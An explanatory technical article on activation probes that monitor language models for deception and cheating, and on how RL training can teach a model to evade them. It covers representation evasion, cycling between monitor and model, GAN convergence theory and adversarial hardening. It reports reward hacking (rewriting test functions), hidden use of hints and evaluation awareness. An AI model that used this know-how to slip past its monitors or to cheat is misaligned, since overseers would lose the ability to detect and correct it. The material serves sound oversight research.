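# Training activation monitors against models that learn to evade them

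## What the monitor sees and how a model can adapt to it

A white-box monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes internally, as well as or instead of the network's output, and flags signs of behaviour such as deception or cheating. Developers of large language models use such monitors because they take little compute to run and because a model's text does not always show how the model arrived at it. If the monitor's output influences a model's training in any way, the training can favour versions of the model whose deception or cheating the monitor misses. The developer can retrain the monitor on those misses, but further training of the model can then produce new ones.

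### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, using information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as lying between the words going in and the words coming out.

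A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from activations. The simplest kind is linear. It takes the activations h at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the text. To train the probe, a researcher collects labeled texts (for example, honest and deceptive ones), runs them through the model, saves the activations and finds the values of w and b that best separate the two groups.

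Suppose a coding model had only two activations per token, and the probe had weights w = (2, −1), constant b = −1 and threshold 0. An honest answer with activations (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the probe doesn't flag it. An answer that rigs its own tests, with activations (2, 1), scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe flags it. On a graph, the threshold is a straight line, and the probe flags every point on one side of it. Moving a point parallel to that line, for instance from (2, 1) to (3, 3), doesn't change its score. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, so their activations can change in thousands of directions without affecting a linear probe's score.

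Those ignored directions matter because a model can represent the same property along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their best probes were right more than 90% of the time. By projecting out the directions they had found and searching for more, they counted between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model, whereas a single linear probe reads only one.

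A probe also needs a rule for combining the many tokens in a text. The obvious rule is to average them, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that averaging over a long prompt obscures a short dangerous passage. They got better results by taking a running average of the token scores and keeping its highest value. Attention probes instead learn how much weight to give each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read a model's eventual answer from partway through its reasoning. Attention probes succeeded, while linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.

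### Measuring a probe

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. The AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds, is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

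A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss most deceptive runs when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a linear probe on transcripts in which an AI agent had made false claims to its user about its work. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The sample is small, and the activations came from a second model that processed the transcripts afterwards, not from the agent. The paper also counts false positives per turn but hits per run, so the false positive rate for a whole honest run can be higher than these percentages.

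When bad runs are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a monitor's flags wrong. If 100 of 100,000 runs are bad, a monitor with a true positive rate of 57% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 57 bad runs and 1,998 good ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags are correct. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues scored their classifiers on a version of the AUC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced so that the low end counts as much as the high end.

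### Why developers use probes

One reason to monitor a model's activations with a probe is that it costs little. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Having a separate language model read every conversation costs far more. An Anthropic team that compared several ways of detecting prompts seeking information on biological weapons estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

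| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection in the tests of Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with running average | about 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | below the probe |
| Medium separate classifier | 9% | above the probe |
| Copy of the main model's last layer, retrained | about 4.25% | similar to the 25% classifier |
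| Large separate classifier | 25% | similar to the retrained layer |

The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's true dimensions confidential, but the order of magnitude is not in much doubt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes for detecting cyberattack requests cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor with similar accuracy. Google now runs such probes in its Gemini models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a production-grade filter they built for Anthropic, which uses a linear probe as its first stage.

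The other reason is that activations can carry information that the output leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The experimenters compared each model's answers with and without the hint to identify which ones the hint had changed. A probe that read the activations before the reasoning began predicted these cases about as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning, and a probe at the end of the reasoning did better. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), the probes were non-linear, and the language model used for comparison, GPT-5-nano, was not a strong monitor.

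Boppana and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models, though only on some tasks. On easy questions that mostly required recall, a probe could read the final answer from the model's activations long before there was any sign of it in the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the written reasoning improved at nearly the same pace in DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models. So the advantage of reading activations depends on how much of its reasoning the model does in its text.

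Anthropic used a more elaborate tool, which translates activations into sentences, and found signs that Claude recognized it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark, though it almost never wrote this. The translations are sometimes wrong, and the tool takes too much compute to run on everything. A probe gives only a single number, but it takes little enough compute to run on every token.

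### Two opponents

A monitor can face two kinds of optimised opponent, or learned evader. One is a search over inputs, in which a person or a program rewrites prompts until the monitor gives a low score. The model's weights stay fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, and the searcher can only look for other text. The Anthropic cost comparison did not test this opponent, because its attack prompts came from people who were attacking other systems. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did little to reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

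The other evader is the monitored model itself while a developer trains it. Training changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to write different text and also to compute different activations for the same text. The data on which the researcher fitted the probe then no longer describe the model. This second evader is the main subject here. It can arise without hostile intent if training rewards a lower monitor score.

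### How training changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with 16 problems per step and 16 answers to each. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and half a point for code that compiled. However, an answer could also redefine the function that ran the tests and earn full marks without solving the problem. Getting a high reward through such a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. If the developer subtracts points whenever a probe flags an answer, training can recover those points by making cheating rarer or by making answers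 that cheat score lower on the probe.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares this to natural selection among tumour cells. The immune system destroys the cells it recognises, which can favour those it does not. The comparison understates the monitor's problem in one respect, because mutations arise regardless of whether they help a cell survive, whereas gradient-based training moves the model in whatever direction raises expected reward. A penalty can therefore create evasive behaviour as well as favour evasive behaviour that already exists.

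Many tasks have no test to pass, so developers use preference training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and fit a "reward model" to them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning with the reward model as the scorer. The reward model learns by minimising −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the preferred and the rejected answer and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score increases relative to the rejected answer's. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves; *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) outlines the derivation.

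A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model trained hard against it can wander into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. In the form that *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives, training maximises the average of

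r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / μ(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model being trained assigns to that answer, μ is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer eight times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses about 0.2 points of reward. Because the penalty depends only on output probabilities, it does not penalize a change in activations that leaves those probabilities the same, however much the change moves a probe's score.

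### Semantic evasion, representation evasion and drift

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model under training can get past a probe.

In semantic evasion, the model changes what it writes so that the monitor misses the behaviour. Training leads the model to exploit errors the monitor already had. Suppose a probe gives low scores to cheating code with long, friendly comments because its training examples of cheating were all short and uncommented. As the model trains against this probe, it shifts from uncommented cheats to commented ones. Probes can have many such errors. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that deception probes rely on accidental features of their training data and flag honest answers even in simple situations. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised AUC by 0.108, against 0.032 for one improved general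 probe, though the researchers chose the matches with hindsight.

In representation evasion, the activations change so that the same text gets a lower score. In the two-number model, suppose a piece of cheating code had activations (2, 1) before training and scored 2. After training, the model writes exactly the same code, but with activations (0.9, 1.3), which score −0.5. Someone reading the code could still see the cheating and object. Wong and colleagues consider this the more worrying of the two kinds of evasion, because other tools that read activations may fail along with the probe, and nothing in the text would reveal the change.

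Representation drift distinguishes them. It is the trained model's probe score on a text minus the original model's score on the same text. In the example above, the drift is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. For a search over inputs, it is always zero because there is only one model. Drift can also occur without evasion. For example, retraining a customer-service model on a new product catalogue, with no monitor involved, could lower all its probe scores on old conversations by 0.1.

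The two kinds of evasion can occur together, and their effects on the score add up. For example, suppose the original model's typical cheat scored 0.9 on a probe with a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained model's typical cheat scores 0.2. If the new cheat scores 0.5 when it is fed to the original model, the change of text accounts for 0.4 of the fall and drift for the remaining 0.3. A developer who has only the final 0.2 cannot tell which kind of evasion has occurred. Wong and colleagues use the original model's activations to distinguish them.

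Retraining the probe is the natural response to either kind of evasion. The central question is then whether repeatedly training the monitor and model against each other converges, so that neither gains by changing further. Training might instead cycle. As the model moves from one set of activations to another, the probe would learn to detect the new set and get worse at detecting the old one, so the monitor's quality would depend on when the developer stopped. Or the scores might settle and look excellent even though the monitor has only learned to detect the model it was trained against and fails on the next one.

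## Writing down the game and finding out whether it can settle

Whether repeated retraining converges depends on what each side can change and what counts as a gain for it. Let φ stand for the monitor's weights and θ for the model's. If a probe outputs a probability m that a text is bad, its usual training loss is

L(φ, θ) = (average of −log m over bad texts) + (average of −log(1 − m) over good texts)

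A bad text that scores 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the first average, and one that scores 0.2 contributes about 1.61. Training the monitor changes φ to lower L. Suppose for now that training the model changes θ only to raise L. The contest is then

min over φ of max over θ of L(φ, θ)

This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains the other loses. The outer player moves first. As written, the developer fixes the monitor and the model then adapts to it, as with a frozen probe, whose weights stay fixed while the model trains. In the reverse order, max over θ of min over φ, the model finishes training and the developer then fits a new probe to it.

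### Two encodings and one check

The order of moves can matter a great deal. Suppose a model can represent a forbidden plan in either of two encodings, A or B, and the monitor can check only one of them. This is the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

| | Model uses A | Model uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks A | caught | missed |
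| Monitor checks B | missed | caught |

A best response is the choice that does best against the opponent's current choice. If the model uses A, the monitor's best response is to check A. The model then switches to B, and the monitor switches to checking B. The model then returns to A, so after four moves the game is back where it began. A developer would measure 100% detection just after retraining the monitor and 0% just after training the model.

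A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing alone. No cell of the table qualifies, but each side can also use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the model uses A with probability p, the better of the two checks catches a fraction equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least half. If the monitor checks A with probability q, the model can pick the encoding checked less often, which limits detection to the smaller of q and 1 − q, at most half. The two limits meet only when p and q are both ½, so at equilibrium the monitor detects half the cases. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) starts from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that the order of min and max makes no difference in a finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies, whereas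 without mixing, whoever moves second in this game always wins.

If there were k equally good encodings and the monitor could check c of them, the same argument would give a detection rate of c/k. With three checks and 20 encodings, the rate would be 15%. Boxo and colleagues counted at least 20 directions for deception in the models they studied, but that does not show that training can move a deceptive plan freely between them. Probes also take so little compute that a developer can run many, and the cycle ends if the monitor checks every encoding.

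A trained probe has one set of weights, so a developer who uses a single probe plays a pure strategy. To play a mixed strategy, the developer would have to keep several probes and pick one at random for each text.

A linear classifier that uses many features can cycle in the same way. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan et al., 2022) studies a game in which an adversary shifts each input feature by up to ε and the classifier then refits on the shifted data. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and ε is 0.5. While the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the adversary pushes the first class's average down to −0.3. The refitted classifier therefore gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then reverses its push, which raises the first class's average to +0.7, and the next refit makes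 the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues proved that, under alternating best responses, a feature's weight can't keep the same sign from one round to the next if the adversary can shift that feature by at least its class average. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the classifier never settles. The game does have an equilibrium in which neither side randomises and the classifier puts no weight on those features. Alternating best responses don't reach it, but training does if the classifier minimises its loss against the adversary's reply to its current weights rather than against the adversary's last move.

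For a probe, the counterpart of ε is how far training can move the activations along a direction without hurting the model's performance. By this reasoning, a durable probe would use only directions along which the activations for honest and deceptive texts differ by more than that distance. The proof assumes that the features are independent within each class and that the adversary can shift each one separately. Training can't shift a language model's activations that freely, so the result shows how a linear monitor can fail to settle but doesn't prove that it must.

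### Small gradient steps

Real training doesn't jump to a best response. Each side takes small steps in the direction that improves its own objective. The simplest game in which this goes wrong is f(x, y) = xy, where the monitor controls x and lowers f, and the evader controls y and raises it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, one simultaneous step is

x_new = x − ηy
y_new = y + ηx

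Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, so after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far away as when it started. It spirals outwards, and each lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and ends 3% further out.

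Gidel, Berard and colleagues compared this rule with two others in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In alternating training, y's update uses the new x, and the pair circles the equilibrium on a closed loop. In the extragradient method, both sides take a trial step, compute their gradients there, then return to where they started and use those gradients for the real step. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). The gradient for x there is 0.1, so the real step lowers x to 0.99 while y rises to 0.1. The squared distance to the equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.9901, and shrinks by the same factor, 1 − η² + η⁴, at every step.

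| Update rule (η = 0.1, start at distance 1) | Distance after 100 steps | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | spirals outwards |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 | circles |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | spirals inwards |

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating steps stay bounded and cycle in this way for games of this type. Developers usually train a monitor and a model by updating one and then the other, so in the simplest setting the training neither settles nor diverges.

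### Why the average can settle when the latest pair does not

In the xy game each step changes x by −ηy. Over T steps the total change in x is therefore −η times the sum of all the values of y, so

average of y = (x at the start − x at the end) / (ηT)

If x stays within bounds, the numerator can't keep growing, so the average shrinks towards zero as T increases. With alternating steps from (1, 0), x stays roughly between −1 and 1. After 1,000 steps the average of y is at most about 0.02, while the current y still swings between −1 and 1. Averaging fails with simultaneous steps because the path doesn't stay bounded. After 1,000 steps the pair is about 145 from equilibrium, and its average is about 1.45 away, further than the starting point.

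This cycling also occurs in other games. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied "follow the regularized leader", a broad family of learning rules in which each player leans towards whatever would have worked best so far. They proved that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof is for continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. Under the same rules, each player's regret (how much better the best single strategy would have done on average, in hindsight) falls towards zero. A monitor could therefore perform very well on average over training and still be cycling. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extended results of this kind to a large class of games with more irregular payoffs.

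A developer deploys one monitor and one model, normally the latest of each, which theorists call the last iterate. Guarantees about averages are not much help here, but they are still common. For example, the algorithm in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) outputs the average of its steps. Other work has looked for rules whose last iterate converges. According to the survey of earlier results in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), extragradient methods and "optimistic" methods both do so in standard zero-sum games. Optimistic methods use recent gradients to predict the next one, which avoids computing a second gradient at each step. The last iterate can converge more slowly than the average, though. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives extragradient rates of 1/√T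 for the last iterate and 1/T for the average.

The strongest recent result is in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the optimistic and extragradient versions of "follow the regularized leader" approach equilibrium exponentially fast in harmonic games, given a small enough step and a mild regularity condition. Harmonic games include two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option. The paper also proves that the plain version moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in a subclass of harmonic games.

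These theorems assume a fixed game. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) describes how the two families, which behave alike in a fixed game, can behave quite differently when the payoffs change. A developer who changes the mix of tasks during training changes the payoffs.

### What is known about two neural networks

All of this theory concerns games with simple payoffs. Most of the evidence on training two neural networks against each other comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Payoffs in such a game have many peaks and valleys for both players. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for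 exchanging min and max, and for global convergence, therefore do not hold.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and analysed an ideal version of it. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of sample x among the real and the generated data. If x is three times as common among real samples, D is 0.75. The only equilibrium generator reproduces the real data exactly, at which point D is ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges to this point under three conditions: both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each small update changes the generator's distribution directly. Practical training changes the weights of a finite network, which breaks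 the first and third conditions, and it usually gives the discriminator only a few steps per round.

When the game is applied to monitors, the activations of honest texts replace the real data, and those of deceptive texts replace the generated data. If training can make the two indistinguishable, the monitor at equilibrium outputs ½ for everything and has an AUC of 0.5, so the game can settle and still leave a useless monitor.

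In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied GAN training close to equilibrium. Their test case, the Dirac-GAN, has one real data point at 0, a generator that places its only sample at θ, and a discriminator ψx. The game depends only on the product ψθ, so it behaves much like xy. Simultaneous steps diverge, and alternating steps circle the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues attributed this to the discriminator. Even when the generator matches the data exactly, nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero, and any remaining slope pushes the generator away again. They then identified which remedies lead to local convergence, meaning that training converges if it starts near equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough.

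| Training method | Converges locally if data fill the whole space | Converges locally if data may lie on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | yes | not always |
| Wasserstein GAN, with or without its usual gradient penalty | not always | not always |
| Noise added to the data | yes | yes |
| Penalty on the discriminator's slope at real or generated data | yes | yes |

For a linear probe, the slope of w·h + b with respect to the activations h is w, so the last remedy is ordinary weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In the xy game, adding 0.1x² to the monitor's loss turns the outward spiral of simultaneous steps into an inward one, and after 100 steps the pair is at about 0.6 of its starting distance from the origin.

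However, the general theorem of Mescheder and colleagues assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and that the discriminator is zero around those data at equilibrium. For a monitor, this is the case where the model can hide completely. A developer hopes the model cannot make deceptive activations look fully honest, but then an equilibrium may not exist. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves this for several kinds of GAN in which the data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce.

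A one-dimensional example with a generator whose curve is too narrow shows why. The generator does best by matching the centre of the data and spreading out as far as it can. The best discriminator then gives higher scores to points further from the centre, since real points lie there more often than generated ones. But against that discriminator, the generator gains by shifting all its samples to one side. The discriminator responds by marking down that side, and the generator moves again. If the generator's curve is too wide instead, Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that two of these kinds of GAN do have an equilibrium. So a generator's inability to match the data doesn't by itself determine whether an equilibrium exists. Balcan and colleagues' game also has an equilibrium, in which the classifier is both stable and useful.

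Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested real networks. They trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss this way. In all six cases its loss fell quickly and its images lost all their quality, because the generator had been stable only while the discriminator kept changing.

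Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) found the same thing using a different method in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They examined the curvature of each network's loss at the end of training. Most of the end points were stable while both networks kept learning, but the generator was always at a saddle point, where it could still have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been held fixed. They compared this to a ball that stays on a saddle only while the saddle rotates. They also found rotation in every GAN they trained, so the circling seen in the toy games also occurs in practice.

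GANs produced good images despite these problems, and their engineering has since improved. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduces a regularised loss that provably converges when training starts near an equilibrium, and its GAN needs none of the usual ad hoc tricks. But a developer who freezes a probe at the end of adversarial training and then trains the model further is repeating Farnia and Ozdaglar's test, and should expect a similar result.

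### Where monitors differ from GANs

A generator can succeed only by fooling the discriminator, but a language model can also earn reward by doing its task honestly, so its game with the monitor is not zero-sum. Suppose the game with two encodings also allows honest work, which earns 0.6, while an undetected cheat earns 1 and a detected one earns 0. If the monitor checks A or B at random with equal probability, cheating earns 0.5 on average, so the model does better by working honestly. Catching half the cheats is therefore enough to deter cheating in this example, though the detection rate needed depends on the rewards.

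At this equilibrium the model doesn't cheat, so the monitor does equally well whatever it checks, and nothing in its training keeps it checking A and B equally often. If it drifts to checking A 90% of the time, a cheat that uses B earns 0.9, which is more than the model earns by not cheating. Similarly, nothing holds the discriminator in the Dirac-GAN at its equilibrium.

GAN discriminators also forget what they learned earlier. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, trained a GAN on data in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator produced only one cluster, the discriminator learned to reject it, and the generator moved to the next. When the generator got back to the first cluster, the discriminator no longer recognised it as overproduced, because it had been training only on the generator's latest output. Thanh-Tung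 and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, likewise concluded that forgetting can stop a GAN from converging. Liang and colleagues got better images and text by penalising changes to the weights that had mattered for recognising earlier samples. Forgetting is easier to avoid with a linear probe, because a developer can save the activations from every stage and refit on all of them in minutes, though one probe may still be unable to classify them all correctly.

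The two sides also don't need to share a loss. A developer cares about how many bad cases fall below the monitor's threshold, but gradient training needs a smooth substitute, such as L, for that count. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) showed that this substitution removes the guarantees of adversarial training. The defender can safely minimise a loss that is never smaller than its error rate, but an adversary that maximises the same loss may not cause many errors, so surviving its attacks is little evidence of robustness. When they gave the adversary its own objective, closer to the actual errors, the trained classifiers were about as robust as those from standard methods and no longer lost robustness late in training. This suggests training a monitor against an evader that looks for texts scoring below the threshold, rather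 than one that only raises the average loss.

The biggest difference from GANs is that the developer keeps the monitor, which plays the discriminator's role. GAN engineers usually ship the generator and throw the discriminator away, so a guarantee that the generator converges is enough for them. Suppose that in the game with two encodings (without the honest option), the model uses A 80% of the time and changes that share by one percentage point per step, while the developer fully retrains the monitor after each step. The monitor checks A until the model settles at using A about 50% of the time. After that, the monitor switches between checking only A and checking only B every step or two, so whichever version the developer ships ignores one encoding completely.

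Some evidence comes from anomaly detection, where the discriminator is worth keeping after training. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to reconstruct normal images and used the discriminator, which most earlier systems had discarded, to spot abnormal ones. The discriminator's AUC swung substantially even between consecutive passes through the data, so its quality as a detector depended on when they stopped training. They therefore ended the adversarial training, froze the generator, and trained the discriminator for 75 more steps to tell the finished generator's good reconstructions from poor ones made by a saved early version. On a video benchmark, the AUC rose by 5.2 percentage points to 98.1% and stayed steady over a wide range of stopping points.

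The anomalies in that benchmark didn't adapt to the detector, so the result doesn't show that such a detector would hold up against a model that keeps training. But it suggests that the last stage of adversarial training is a poor place to take the final monitor from, and that earlier opponents are worth saving.

### Reading the training logs

The two losses can mislead, although they are the obvious things to log. In the xy game with alternating steps, the payoff passes through zero, its equilibrium value, four times in each lap. Berard and colleagues warn that one player's gradient can be close to zero while the other player is still moving, so a developer should log the combined size of both gradients.

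A more direct measure is the duality gap. To compute it, a developer freezes the monitor and finds the highest loss the model can cause it, then freezes the model and finds the lowest loss a monitor can achieve against it. The gap is the first result minus the second, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the game with two encodings, measured by the share of cheats missed, the gap is 1 at every unmixed pair of choices and 0 when both sides mix half and half. In the xy game, if x and y can range from −2 to 2, the gap is 2(|x| + |y|), which stays above 1.9 throughout the alternating loop even though the payoff repeatedly crosses zero.

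*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) reports that on toy datasets this gap went to zero for every stable GAN once it had learned the data, and that the gap also revealed runs in which the generator kept jumping between clusters. A developer can only estimate the gap, by giving each side a short extra training run. If a run stops early or gets stuck, the estimate is too low. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) found plain estimates close to zero in GANs that had collapsed or diverged. Nudging the weights before each extra run corrected this. A GAN may also have no Nash equilibrium to reach, so *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) measures the distance to a weaker kind of equilibrium, proposed by Farnia and Ozdaglar, in which the discriminator may adjust a little in response to the generator.

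For a monitor, half of the duality gap is easy to calculate, because refitting a linear probe on a fixed model takes little compute and the probe's loss has no suboptimal local minima. The other half requires training the language model further, which takes a lot of compute.

A developer can run a check that takes less compute by saving the monitor and the model from each round and scoring every monitor on every model. In the best-response cycle between A and B, the grid of scores looks like a chessboard. The monitor from round 5, for example, catches the models from rounds 1, 3 and 5 and misses those from rounds 2 and 4. If the model moves to a new encoding each round and the monitor stops detecting the old ones, scores are good only on the diagonal, where the monitor and model come from the same round. If the contest has settled, the later rows look alike, and so do the later columns.

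Noise can also make a score rise and fall, but the xy game suggests two ways to tell it from cycling. When the scores are cycling, the two sides peak about a quarter of a cycle apart, because each responds to the other's current position. A cycle also takes about 2π/η steps, so halving both learning rates should roughly double its length. This second test will be less clear with optimisers that adjust their own step sizes.

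The monitor can also stop distinguishing good texts from bad. It then scores everything about ½, L stays near 1.39 (2 ln 2), and its AUC falls to 0.5. Goodfellow's equilibrium and a broken monitor both produce these values. A fresh probe, trained from scratch on the current model's activations, can tell the two cases apart. If it separates good from bad texts easily, the information is still in the activations and the old monitor had stopped learning. If it fails too, the model may have hidden the property from probes of that type, although a more powerful probe might still find it.

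The model's training can also stall. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the discriminator confidently rejects everything, the generator's original loss, log(1 − D), becomes almost flat. At D = 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score has magnitude 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the alternative they recommended, −log D. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a monitor that gives every answer to a problem the same penalty, so the penalty provides no basis for favouring one answer over another. The log then shows near-perfect detection while the model keeps cheating at the same rate. Distinguishing this from a model that has switched to honest work requires counting actual cheats without using the monitor.

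| What has happened | Monitor's score on the current model | Monitor's score on saved earlier models | Result of freezing the monitor and training the model further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, monitor useful | steady, above chance | steady | little change |
| Settled, model fully hidden | AUC about 0.5, also for a fresh probe | may still be high | little change |
| Cycling | rises and falls repeatedly | good on some, poor on others, in a repeating pattern | detection falls quickly |
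| Stable only while both sides learn | steady | varies | detection falls quickly |
| Monitor has stopped learning | AUC about 0.5, but a fresh probe does well | often poor | little change, since the monitor gives no useful signal |
| Model's training has stalled | near-perfect, with cheating as common as before | high | little change until some cheats score lower than others |

The fourth row is the easiest to mistake for success because every ordinary curve is flat. Only the freezing test distinguishes it from the first row, and the test has to run long enough for the model to find a way to lower its loss.

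## Hardening a monitor on the cases it misses

A search for texts that a monitor misses is useful for more than testing, because the developer can add those texts to the monitor's training data. Repeating this is known as adversarial training. Each round has five steps:

1. Search for bad cases that score below the monitor's threshold.
2. Check that each one really is bad.
3. Add the confirmed cases to a pool that also holds the cases from earlier rounds.
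4. Retrain the monitor on a mix of the pool and ordinary data, and reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate the same.
5. Run a new search against the retrained monitor.

Retesting the monitor on the old cases can't replace the new search, because the monitor has now trained on them. Keeping those cases in the pool makes the cycling described in the previous section less likely.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran this loop on language models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, turned into text classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Each round added 200 newly found cases to the pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some from ordinary data. On several tasks, the search's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models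 of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. However, training could adjust the whole network in these classifiers, while in a linear probe it can adjust only one weight per activation.

Step 2 is easy to neglect. A rewritten request may score low because rewriting made it harmless, and adding it to the pool as a bad case would train the monitor to flag harmless text. An automated search can also exploit flaws in the scoring. When Kramár and colleagues automated part of their search for attacks on Gemini's monitors, the search sometimes found prompts that crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Some tasks have no automatic check. Partly for this reason, human contractors wrote the attacks for *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), with the help of software. Training on those attacks made the classifier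 more robust without worsening its performance on ordinary data.

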